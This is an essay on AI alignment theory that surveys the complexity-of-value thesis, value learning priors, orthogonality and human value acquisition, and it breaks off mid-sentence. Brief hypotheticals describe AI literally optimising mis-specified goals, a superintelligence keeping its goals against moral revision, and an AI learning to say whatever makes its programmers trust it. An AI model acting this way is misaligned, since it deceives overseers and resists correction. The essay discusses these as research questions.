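# The Complexity of Human Values and the Prior an AI Needs to Learn Them

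## Background: why a machine would have to learn what people value

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people actually want. One of the field's oldest arguments is that human values are complicated, probably too complicated for a programmer to write down as instructions, so a machine would have to learn them. Whatever evidence the machine gets about people will fit more than one account of what they care about. Which account it chooses will depend partly on the assumptions it started with, which statisticians call a prior. The argument concludes that a safe AI needs a good prior about human values, though critics reply that the main difficulty is something else.

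### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the early work on this subject took place. His 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that grants wishes but has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time with a probability that depends on the outcome. If the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to land tails as heads. In general, the pump multiplies each future's ordinary probability by that future's chance of not being reset.

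The user of the pump sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building while their elderly mother is trapped inside. The pump does not accept instructions in English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother, lets the machine identify her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body away from the centre, which fulfils the wish exactly as entered. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and makes any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely, but a burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

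Adding exceptions to the wish does not help much. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user wanted her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and would accept the death of the family dog if it were necessary to save her, but would prefer to avoid it. The wish included none of these preferences. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

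The story depends on how strongly the pump changes the odds. Suppose the mother has a one-in-ten chance of being rescued by firefighters and a one-in-a-million chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the pump raises its chance over 100,000 times as much as the rescue's. A weaker pump would usually have led to the rescue. The worry is about powerful optimisation, so people who raise it talk mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

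### The basic terms

A utility function is a rule that assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. One that captured what the user cared about would score the mother being safe above her being burned but alive, and both far above her being dead. A reward function scores states and actions, and engineers use it to train an agent or to describe what an agent seeks. For example, a chess program might earn one point for a win and nothing for anything else. A proxy is a measurable or simplified stand-in for what someone wants. Distance from the building was a proxy for rescue. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the more familiar example of teachers who aim at examination scores instead of understanding.

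Theorists often measure how complicated something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, a concept from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in a fixed programming language. A sequence of a million alternating ones and zeros has a very low K because one line of code can print it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Conditional complexity, K(x|w), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given w. For example, drawing the coastline of Norway from scratch takes a long program, but a very short one is enough on a computer that already holds an atlas, because the program only has to name the page. Similarly, human values might take a long program to specify from scratch but a much shorter one for a system that already has a detailed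 model of the world and the people in it.

A prior is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data, either as explicit probabilities or as a bias in how it learns. For example, a doctor who hears a cough thinks of a cold before tuberculosis. In pretraining, a language model is trained to predict large amounts of text, including many apologies, court judgments and advice columns, before its developers train it to behave in a chosen way.

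Value learning is inferring what people value from their behaviour, judgments or words. A household robot does this when it notices that its owner always steps around the sleeping dog and concludes that the owner would rather not wake it. Value loading is making an AI act on chosen values, which in this example means getting the robot to step around the dog too. Writers have not always distinguished the two. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) lists the phrases as alternative names for one process, in which an agent selects the values it will come to possess. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses "value learning" to cover both learning human values and then trying to act on them. The distinction matters because much of the later disagreement is about whether an AI that learns human values will therefore act on them.

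### The argument in five steps

1. Human values are complex. No short, directly stated goal would lead a powerful AI to produce an outcome people would call good. This is the complexity of value thesis, and its first support is the apparent variety of things people care about for their own sake, from friendship to freedom to truth.

2. So nobody can write them down directly. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asks how a programmer would express a utility function for happiness. Programming languages have no such term, and defining it as a kind of enjoyment only replaces one undefined word with another. The definition has to end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Heylighen adds that people rely on most of their values without being aware of them, so they could not dictate the full list even to a very patient programmer.

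3. So a machine must learn them. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares the task to recognising a cat in a video, where writing the rule by hand is close to hopeless but training a system works. The general strategy of building a machine to learn what one cannot program is at least as old as Alan Turing, as Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, points out.

4. Learning succeeds only with a suitable prior. The prior must be expressive, which means that it can represent the true hypothesis about human values and gives it some weight. It must also be informative, which means that it gives the true hypothesis enough weight for a feasible amount of data to single it out.

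5. So a safe AI needs a rich prior, one that is both expressive and informative about human values.

The fourth step is easiest to follow in a proposal that Daniel Dewey made in 2011, which the Alignment Forum describes in its entry on value learning. Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, and a probability for each, given everything it has observed so far. It acts on the weighted average. In Petersen's illustration an agent is 3% confident in a function U₁ and 17% confident in U₂, so it values an outcome at 0.03U₁ + 0.17U₂ and so on through the pool. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, then

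P(U | data) ∝ P(data | U) × P(U),

where P(U) is the prior. A utility function that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever people say or do. And if two functions predict the data equally well, the ratio between them never moves from where the prior put it.

The second property is the dangerous one. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, imagines showing a learner examples of happy, smiling humans labelled "high value". At first the AI makes people smile, and the method looks like a success. Once it is clever enough to build things molecule by molecule, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Both "happy people" and "smiling shapes" fitted every example, and more examples of the same sort would not have distinguished them. Either the prior had to favour happy people, or somebody had to think of a case that told the two apart. *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading group's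 guide to Bostrom's book, left as a research question what kind of prior, over what kind of value functions, such an AI should have.

Some of the inferences in the numbered argument are loose. Learning may not be the only alternative to programming. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that a high-fidelity digital copy of a human brain might inherit human motives, though the copying could also corrupt them. A system with a narrow job might need only a small part of human morality. The conclusion also covers only one thing an AI needs and leaves open how much else it needs.

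### The counterargument

Critics start from that last gap. They argue that a system able to deal with people at all must model what people care about, so it would learn this complex information in the course of becoming competent. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made this point early on, in a response to Bostrom that *Superintelligence 20*, another guide from the same reading group, quotes at length. Davis thought that understanding ethics as people now understand it was one of the easier problems facing AI. A machine would need that understanding to follow a story, and would need it even more to manipulate people. In the vocabulary above, K(values) may be enormous while K(values|w) is modest for any system whose world model w is good enough to make the system a concern.

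Davis also found it hard to see what technical difficulty would remain in getting an AI to follow a morality it understood. Soares replies, more convincingly, that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent; they understand the process that made them and still want the same things. But this reply also supports the critics, because if a machine can know human values in full and still pursue something else, the amount of information in those values is no longer the obstacle. The outcome depends on whether the learned values become the system's goals, and on goal stability, which means that those goals tend to stay the same through learning, reflection and self-modification. It may also depend on corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct, retrain or shut down the system when the first attempt has gone wrong.

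Simple goals have this trouble too. In another of Soares's examples, programmers build a machine to make diamonds, and define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then develops a better physics of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model of the world contains nothing labelled "atom", so it can no longer identify what it was supposed to make.

Defenders of the five steps can accept all this and still say that complexity makes matters worse. They usually add the fragility of value thesis, which holds that a powerful system strongly optimising a goal slightly different from human values produces little that humans value. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of values that take 1,000 bytes to specify, where training data that leave 50 of those bytes ambiguous could be very bad. On this view,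 there are more ways to give an AI the wrong goal when the intended goal is complex, and the errors are harder to spot.

### The orthogonality thesis

Both sides assume that a clever machine would not find good values on its own. This assumption is usually called the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom stated it in 2012 as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and "intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Bostrom allowed for exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal.

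Yudkowsky draws on David Hume's observation that statements about what is do not by themselves yield statements about what ought to be. He argues that a utility function holds information that an agent's beliefs do not. For example, if a mind prefers a flourishing civilisation to a universe of paperclips, reversing the sign of that preference in its calculations would make it prefer the paperclips without removing any of its knowledge.

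*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) argues that a superintelligence could understand morality and still keep immoral goals. One objection is that smarter people tend to reason better about morality, so a superintelligence should recognise that killing everyone is wrong. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Cannon make a similar argument, pointing out that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and revise them. Dung grants that a superintelligence could do the same, but thinks it would usually have a reason not to. Someone who wants their football team to win has a reason to avoid any change of heart that would have them join the other side. Similarly, a system whose only final goal is G will usually see a switch to moral goals as bad for G, however well it understands morality. This seems right, but while it explains why bad goals would last, it does little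 to show which goals a machine is likely to start with.

Heylighen challenges that point, arguing that Bostrom's thesis does not apply to language models because they absorb human values together with human knowledge when they learn from human writing. But Bostrom's thesis is about all possible machines, and Heylighen's argument covers only those built in one way. He also accepts that the models' values came from people. If he is right, language models are a case of step 3 going well, and nobody has shown that intelligence finds good values without human help.

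The orthogonality thesis does not establish that human values are complex. As explained on Arbital, paperclip maximisers could be possible even if the right goal were very short, in which case building a benevolent machine might not be especially hard. The complexity thesis is the further claim that no such short goal exists.

### How the argument developed

After the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky developed these ideas in the blog posts "Magical Categories" (August 2008) and "Value is Fragile" (January 2009). *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a conference paper by Yudkowsky (2011), addressed people who respond to the problem by proposing a simple design. It recommended learning human values in detail, and inheriting from them, as the basis for anything more ambitious. In the same year, Dewey proposed a probability distribution over utility functions.

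Later accounts usually trace the phrase "value-loading problem" to Bostrom's 2014 book, but he had already used it in a footnote two years earlier. Bostrom devoted a chapter of the book to the problem and reviewed candidate methods, including coding values by hand, artificial evolution, reinforcement learning, and "motivational scaffolding", in which an AI starts with temporary goals and its makers replace them once it has concepts good enough to express the real ones. This last method already assumes that an AI might understand values before they are loaded. Soares's 2015 MIRI report turned the subject into a list of technical problems, including how a learner could notice that its training data lack information about some dimension people care about, and then ask about it.

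All of this came before machines that could discuss ethics in ordinary language, which have become common since ChatGPT's public release in 2022. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) follows the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini in holding that language models show consistently high moral understanding, and that this makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded request. Yudkowsky added a note to the Outcome Pump essay in May 2024, while researchers were disputing how much of the old problem such models had solved. He wrote that the essay was about the complexity of what people would need to get a superintelligence to want, and had never been about what one could predict or understand.

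## What it means to call human values complex

The complexity of value thesis is narrower than its name suggests. The Arbital entry on it (Yudkowsky et al., last revised April 2016) considers an AI that has to be complete as soon as its programmers stop typing and will never take advice from people or study them. The entry argues that such an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of information, and that one that directly wanted something simple would not do acceptably well.

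### The exact claim

On Arbital, the thesis counts as true if people have no reliable, workable and morally acceptable way to write an AI's object-level preferences in an algorithmically simple form and still get enough of the possible value when they run the AI. Object-level preferences describe the desired world directly, as in "make as many people happy as possible". "Enough" is loosely defined, but the editors mention both 90% and 20% of potential value, so they think simple goals would fail badly. Because the method must be reliable, the thesis would still be true if some forty-line goal would produce a wonderful future but nobody could tell it apart beforehand from thousands of forty-line goals that would not.

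An instruction such as "find out what people want and do it" is also short, but the thesis does not rule it out. An earlier wording of the entry, preserved in its LessWrong edit history, exempts both rules of induction that learn complicated distinctions from labelled examples and systems that model humans to learn what they want. In a comment, Yudkowsky explained that he called such solutions "meta" because they add a level of indirection. His examples included an AI that notices ambiguities in its training examples and asks about them, and coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. An indirect goal is short because most of the information stays in people's heads until the AI looks for it.

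A machine that learned human values from people would therefore not be a counterexample to the thesis. One commenter on the entry asked whether the thesis then mattered in practice, arguing that people are in no position to commit irrevocably to a specification of what they want, and would not be even if everyone felt certain of wanting only diamonds. The reply was that complexity might also affect modest requests. An AI that has to paint all the cars pink must take into account that nobody wants galaxies full of pink cars, and one that has to pause at the press of a button needs a criterion for what counts as pausing. If a few lines of code could settle such cases, people could build a machine for limited tasks and postpone decisions about humanity's future. Otherwise, the complexity of human values would be a problem even for limited tasks.

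### Things people value for their own sake

The first support for the thesis is intrinsic complexity, the claim that what people want from an AI consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The usual illustration is William Frankena's list, in *Ethics* (1973), of eighteen groups of things that philosophers had considered good in themselves. It includes health, pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, almost any philosopher who has tackled the question would find their answer on the list, though it doesn't explicitly include wildernesses or animal species.

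According to the Arbital entry, the claim that people want most of these things only as a means to one of the others, such as happiness, seems plausible only for agents with little power. Giving someone slightly more freedom often makes them slightly happier, so a weak happiness maximiser might well promote freedom. A very powerful one would have better options, such as manufacturing many brains and setting each to maximum happiness, and would then have no use for freedom. Anyone who finds that outcome appalling seems to have wanted freedom for itself.

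Frankena's own conclusions fit the thesis less neatly. He noted that the entries overlap and that others could be added, so the length of the list does not measure anything. He also thought that only the experience of these things is good in itself, and that some kind of satisfaction and some kind of excellence make such experiences good. Reducing the eighteen items to these two features does not make them simple to specify. Frankena thought that satisfactions such as contentment and bliss differ in kind and cannot be measured on a common scale, and that excellence depends on the activity, so gymnastics, mathematics and kindness each have their own standard. He ruled out any purely quantitative way of calculating intrinsic value. An English reader already knows what "satisfaction" and "excellence" cover, but a programmer would still have to supply all those standards.

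The same problem can arise within a single item. In an imaginary conversation on Arbital, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first offers a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After more explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The teacher explains that people want their beliefs to be true and their friends to be real. The AI then asks what makes a human relationship good. At each step, it needs a fact it could not have worked out from the earlier answers.

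The editors call this "a very bad example" that may still provide a useful intuition. They are right to be cautious, because they wrote both sides of the conversation and gave the AI no background knowledge of people. A human teenager would need far fewer explanations. The editors also compare the task to writing a rule for recognising cats, but Soares acknowledged in his version of that comparison that machines can learn things nobody can write down.

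### Why facts might be simpler than values

According to the entry, even a clever AI may generalise less well about ethics than about physics, because factual reasoning has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Humans evolved to find fruit trees, avoid poisonous snakes and notice who was plotting against them, not to predict planetary motion. But the brains that evolved for those practical tasks had enough of the general method for people to later work out general relativity.

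They see no comparable core to ethics. An AI that learns to behave well in situations A, B and C may still behave badly in a very different situation D, because D may depend on a value that the first three never involved. They would even be suspicious of an AI that gave correct moral answers with no apparent source for them, because they think it would more probably have learned to say whatever made its programmers trust it.

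The contrast is plausible but slightly overstated, because people do generalise about morality. A child who has learned not to read her sister's diary can usually see, years later, what is wrong with reading a colleague's email. Perhaps ideas such as privacy and consent form a partial core that covers many cases. Or perhaps the child manages only because she already shares so much with the people whose privacy is at stake. Either way, mistakes about facts are easier to discover. Engineers with a mistaken theory of rockets find out when their rockets explode, whereas a machine with mistaken values can succeed at everything it attempts without ever meeting evidence that those values are wrong.

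### The counting argument

The second support for the thesis is incompressibility, the claim that no principle will reduce all these values to something very short. This claim rests on arithmetic that anyone can check.

There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits. A program is itself a string of bits, and the number of possible programs shorter than n − k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1.

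Each program outputs at most one string, so of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ can have a program more than k bits shorter than the string. That is less than 1 in 2ᵏ. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten bits. Saving more than three bits requires a program of six bits or fewer, and only 127 of those exist, so less than an eighth of the strings can be shortened that much.

Arbital's example is a specification 1,000 bytes long, and the entry gives odds of less than 1 in 1,024 that such a string will compress to 990 bytes. The odds are far lower than that. The figure of 1,024 is 2¹⁰, which would fit a saving of ten bits, but ten bytes is 80 bits. Fewer than 1 in 2⁷⁹ strings, or about one in 600 billion trillion, can be compressed that much. For compression to ten bytes, which is closer to what a simple theory of value would need, the odds are less than 1 in 2⁷⁹¹⁹.

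These numbers apply to strings drawn at random, with every string equally likely. A string produced another way can look patternless and still have a short description. For example, a short program can print the first 8,000 binary digits of pi. Human values came from genes and upbringing, not a random draw, and we can't tell from these numbers alone how much regularity those processes gave them.

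Defenders can restate the argument without the lottery. Very few of the goals an agent might have are simple. For people to have one of those few, some process would have had to instill it cleanly and subordinate everything else to it. But the brain appears to be full of accidental detail, and it would be surprising if all that detail added up to one simple rule. Critics can reply that much of the detail has nothing to do with values. Someone with Tourette syndrome who swears involuntarily does not necessarily value swearing, and someone who easily gets hooked on gambling does not value that susceptibility for its own sake. The restated argument therefore makes it reasonable to presume that human values are complex, but a simple theory that worked would overturn that presumption.

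We also can't settle the matter by calculating K(values), even with the values written out in full, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Finding a short program would show that K is small, but failing to find one, even after a long search, would not show that K is large.

### Hedonism and other simple theories

The best-known simple theory is hedonism, which holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. It has had defenders since Epicurus, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them as a minority of the philosophers who have written on the subject. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) test such theories by imagining a "Golem Genie", which is immensely powerful and takes every instruction literally. It gives you fifty years to come up with a set of moral principles, then enforces them throughout the universe forever.

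A genie that maximised pleasure might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its most pleasurable moment. Defining pleasure more carefully does not obviously help. Some neuroscientists think pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. If so, the genie could rewire people to feel the maximum gloss while lying motionless on the ground. If the goal were to minimise suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. People's desires are inconsistent and often conflict with those of others, so a genie told to satisfy them might do best by changing them all into a desire to lie quietly. Strict rules do no better, because a machine that must never harm anyone has no permitted action when every option, including doing nothing, harms somebody.

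Less familiar proposals have had similar problems. In 2009 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing sensory data, which he thought would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that it could instead build devices that encrypted very regular streams of ones and zeros and then revealed the keys. Each revelation would bring a large gain in compression without any science or art.

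Muehlhauser and Helm fairly describe their cases as prompts to intuition. A committed hedonist can accept the universe of tiny blissful minds and say that it only sounds bad. The failure of a dozen theories is also weak evidence about the rest. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 bytes. Most of them make no sense as goals, but philosophers have examined very few of the others.

A deeper objection is that a person's real values may be the ones they would endorse after careful reflection, in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Much of the apparent complexity might then be behaviour that they would discard on reflection. People get bored, for example, but someone who thought about it for long enough might see no reason to preserve boredom in an ideal future. A person who already feels that morality ought to be simple might end up with very simple values.

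One reply from defenders is that some complicated values tend to perpetuate themselves, since people who love their families and enjoy variety will want to go on doing so. But false beliefs can do the same, and that is no reason to keep them. A better reply is that the supposedly simple theories are not very simple. A utilitarian has to decide whether two identical digital minds count twice, whether storing a larger number in a memory register makes a pleasure ten times as valuable, whether to maximise the total or the average, and how to compare infinite worlds. After centuries of utilitarianism, nobody has a version precise enough to program. Hedonism therefore needs a longer specification than its slogan suggests, though it might still be much shorter than one for everything on Frankena's list.

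The Arbital entry concedes that nobody can establish the thesis definitively without first settling what makes values correct, and it gives reflective equilibrium as one candidate. That seems right, and it leaves open one reading of the thesis, that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. The other reading, that nobody can now write down a short goal and know it is good enough, is already settled, because even people who expect a simple answer have yet to produce one.

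### Complex values and complex outcomes

A goal can be much more complex than the world it would produce. Imagine an alien with all the values of an ordinary human and one extra desire, stronger than the rest combined, to fill the universe with matter that does nothing except feel pleasure. As long as he cannot do this, he seems like anyone else. If a superintelligent AI inherited his values, it would make the universe extremely uniform, even though those values are slightly more complex than a human's.

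This matters because human values may have a milder version of the same structure. Limited resources can fully satisfy most desires. If only a few human values keep growing with the available resources, those few would largely determine a distant future. An AI that had only those values might then achieve most of what people want, provided that values add together. If they instead multiply, so that an enormous amount of pleasure is worth nothing without some freedom, leaving out the more easily satisfied values would make the others worthless too. Nobody knows which human values grow in this way, or how they combine.

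Simple goals can also lead to results that look very complicated. "Win at Go" is a short instruction, but the programs that carry it out well are elaborate. Such results may still be simple in the technical sense. If the possible outcomes form a finite set, a program could check each one against the goal and output the first one that meets it best. The program's length is at most the complexity of the set plus the complexity of the goal plus a constant, so a simple goal over a simple set always has at least one simple solution. That program might take longer than the age of the universe to run, and a real machine would have to use other methods and might reach a different solution. A future full of intricate engineering would therefore not be evidence that the AI responsible for it had rich values.

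### The choice of language, and the cost of simulated evolution

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language with a single-character command that prints a complete specification of human values, and in that language K(values) would be tiny. The standard answer is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with the help of an interpreter, so the values of K in languages A and B differ by at most a constant:

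|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages and not on x. For very long strings the constant hardly matters. For a specification of 1,000 bytes it could matter a great deal, because the interpreter may be longer than that. To say that values are complex is really to say that they are complex in a language whose designers did not have human values in mind.

Even in a neutral language, there may be a short program that finds human values. The Arbital entry describes a machine with perhaps 100 internal states that replays entire evolutionary histories. It creates a hundred billion intelligent species and discards all but one that resembles humanity. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so this program would count as short however long it took. Identifying the right species would also take little information, since 37 bits are enough to number a hundred billion candidates.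 The claim that K(values) is large could therefore be literally false.

The editors exclude this machine because it would need an absurd amount of computing power and because creating and destroying whole species of thinking beings would be an atrocity. Their truth condition therefore refers to workable and acceptable methods. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the thesis partly a claim about how much computation is feasible.

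### Complexity given a model of human life

The simulated history would spend nearly all its effort on recreating people, and comparatively little on picking out what they care about. Conditional complexity separates those two costs. If w is a detailed model of the world, including human life, then

K(values) ≤ K(w) + K(values|w) + a small amount for joining the two programs.

K(w) is presumably enormous, but an AI may acquire w anyway while learning to do useful work. The further information needed to specify human values would then be only K(values|w).

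Researchers can now roughly measure this sort of saving for ordinary tasks. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. They then let the program use a pretrained language model without counting the model toward the program's length. On school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models they tested initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale.

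How much a model shortens the program depends on how good the result has to be. The smallest of the three models needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After its developers trained it further on data that included such problems, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score very little. All these lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure how long a program would have to be without any model. The tasks they studied had clear scores, but no comparable test exists for getting human values right.

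An earlier experiment dealt more directly with values. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o compress people's choices between pairs of answers into a short list of principles. GPT-4o then used the list to predict other choices that had not been used to write it. On ordinary human choices, the model agreed with people about as well without the list as with it, so in the terms above it needed hardly any extra information.

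The researchers then reversed all the choices, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with these reversed choices only 27% of the time without principles and 66% of the time with principles drawn from 65 examples. In a larger test, the figures were 34% without principles and 61% with them. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists, so a description that is adequate for one model can be too short for another. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the compression loses information and that different lists can fit the same data. The lists were also not the best compression available, since the single instruction "pick the answer you would normally reject" would have scored about 73% on the smaller test.

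Together, these results make it plausible that K(values) is large while K(values|w) is small. If K(values|w) is small, a machine with a good model of human life would need only a short additional instruction to pick out what people value. But the model would also contain what people say they value, what they buy, and what they praise when others are watching. A short instruction could pick out any of those too, so somebody would still have to find the instruction that picks out what people value.

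## How people acquire complex values

Children come to care about friendship, fairness and privacy without anyone defining these for them. Human development is the only known case of a learner acquiring complex human values, so it may show how much a learner needs at the start. Newborns are not blank slates, but they have no view on whether it is wrong to read someone else's diary. Researchers disagree about how much of people's eventual values is already present at birth.

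### One criterion, many drives

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, counting the copies in relatives. Biologists call this standard inclusive genetic fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why evolution did not produce people who want only to maximise it. Such people would not need a separate appetite for food. They would eat because people who starve have no children, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets became bad for their health.

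Yudkowsky argues that no early brain could have used the goal of leaving more descendants. An animal that eats ripe fruit in autumn may store fat, survive the winter and breed in spring, but it cannot foresee any of this. If sugar tastes good, the animal only has to learn where the fruit is. Animals evolved similar rewards for sex, nest-building, helping siblings and scaring off rivals. By the time human ancestors could plan, they already had these rewards, and they made plans to get more of them. An engineer might then have rebuilt the brain around a single goal, but evolution could not, because it works by small changes. Humans were left with "a thousand shards of desire", and they still pursue the things they desire, such as chocolate, even when doing so no longer leads to more descendants.

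This explains well why people want many things instead of one. But the "thousand" is not a count, and the essay gives no estimate of how much information the drives contain.

### How much the genome can hold

An upper limit is easy to work out. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the total is

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 750 megabytes.

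The genome can hold far too little information to specify the brain's wiring connection by connection. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) shows this with a simple calculation. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections.

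The part of the genome that affects motivation is much smaller than the full 750 megabytes, because natural selection seems to preserve only a small fraction of it. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared pairs of mammal genomes to find stretches where selection had removed insertions and deletions. That 8.2% is about 62 megabytes, which also has to cover bones, enzymes, the immune system and everything else in the body. Nobody has measured how much of that shapes drives and emotions.

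The figure covers only the genome, which has no effect without a living cell, so in the earlier terms it is an upper limit on conditional complexity, given the cell. The limit is also loose. Sixty-two megabytes is about 500 million bits, which would be a very long specification for a programmer to write, so the size of the genome does not show that the innate part of human values is simple.

### Circuits that steer a learning brain

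Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of how a small innate part of the brain could train a large learned part. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, produces little of use at birth and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. Differences in these signals would explain why humans learn social deception while squirrels learn to bury nuts, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

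People respond emotionally to things no innate circuit could recognize. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel ashamed, even though nothing in the brainstem represents scientists. To explain this, Byrnes suggests that the learning subsystem contains circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do.

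Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. An innate circuit makes a baby laugh when there is a slight sign of danger but the baby is otherwise safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem, then keeps the connections that help predict laughter and weakens the rest. As the child learns more abstract ideas of threat and confusion, the assessor can come to respond to a joke or an awkward silence, even though the innate circuit still contains no concept of a joke.

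Parts of this theory have experimental support. Researchers have found play and laughter circuits in tickled rats, and neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send separate signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. The writer in Asterisk is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

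Byrnes's division does not specify how complex the innate rewards are. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, note that recent atlases of the mouse brain show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex has far more neurons. They interpret this variety as a sign of a complex innate reward function. But those regions also control reflexes such as swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and in coordination with breathing, so many of the cell types may have nothing to do with what an animal wants. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring their framework, so their interpretation is not independent support for his, although the cell counts are still evidence.

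### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope give experience a larger role. In their theory, which CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises, a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. Turner and Pope think people learn their shards, unlike Yudkowsky's similarly named shards, which evolution supplied. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a "friendship" shard that influences decisions involving friends.

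Turner's main argument that the innate part of human values is simple is in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. The genome could not make people fear death simply by connecting the concept of death to a fear circuit, because each brain learns that concept for itself and stores it in a place the genome cannot predict. AI developers would have the same problem if they tried to reward a network for thinking about trees before it had learned what trees are. The genome can connect circuits to the retina, whose position is fixed, so an innate detector for cute faces is possible, but one for cheating on a partner probably isn't.

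One reply is that the concept of a person might form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner answers that people born blind also care about others, even though their brains are organised very differently. This is a strong objection to a detector at a fixed location, but it does not rule out other kinds. A reader of the essay argued that newer parts of the brain learn to predict the signals of older, body-based circuits, which gives the genome indirect access to learned ideas. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off an old fear response. Turner accepted that some of this probably happens but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts. Byrnes's Thought Assessors would be one way for the genome to gain access to those concepts.

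In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences on learning. This criticism seems fair. A teenager who becomes a vegetarian after reading an argument has changed what they value, and a history of rewarded meals does not explain that change very well. Turner's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because by "simple" he means simpler than a built-in detector for something like high status, as a neural network's training code is simpler than the trained network. A genetic contribution of several megabytes could still be simple in this sense.

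### What experience adds

However small the innate part is, it does not limit the complexity of the values a person ends up with. If a learner's values depend on what it started with and what happened to it, then

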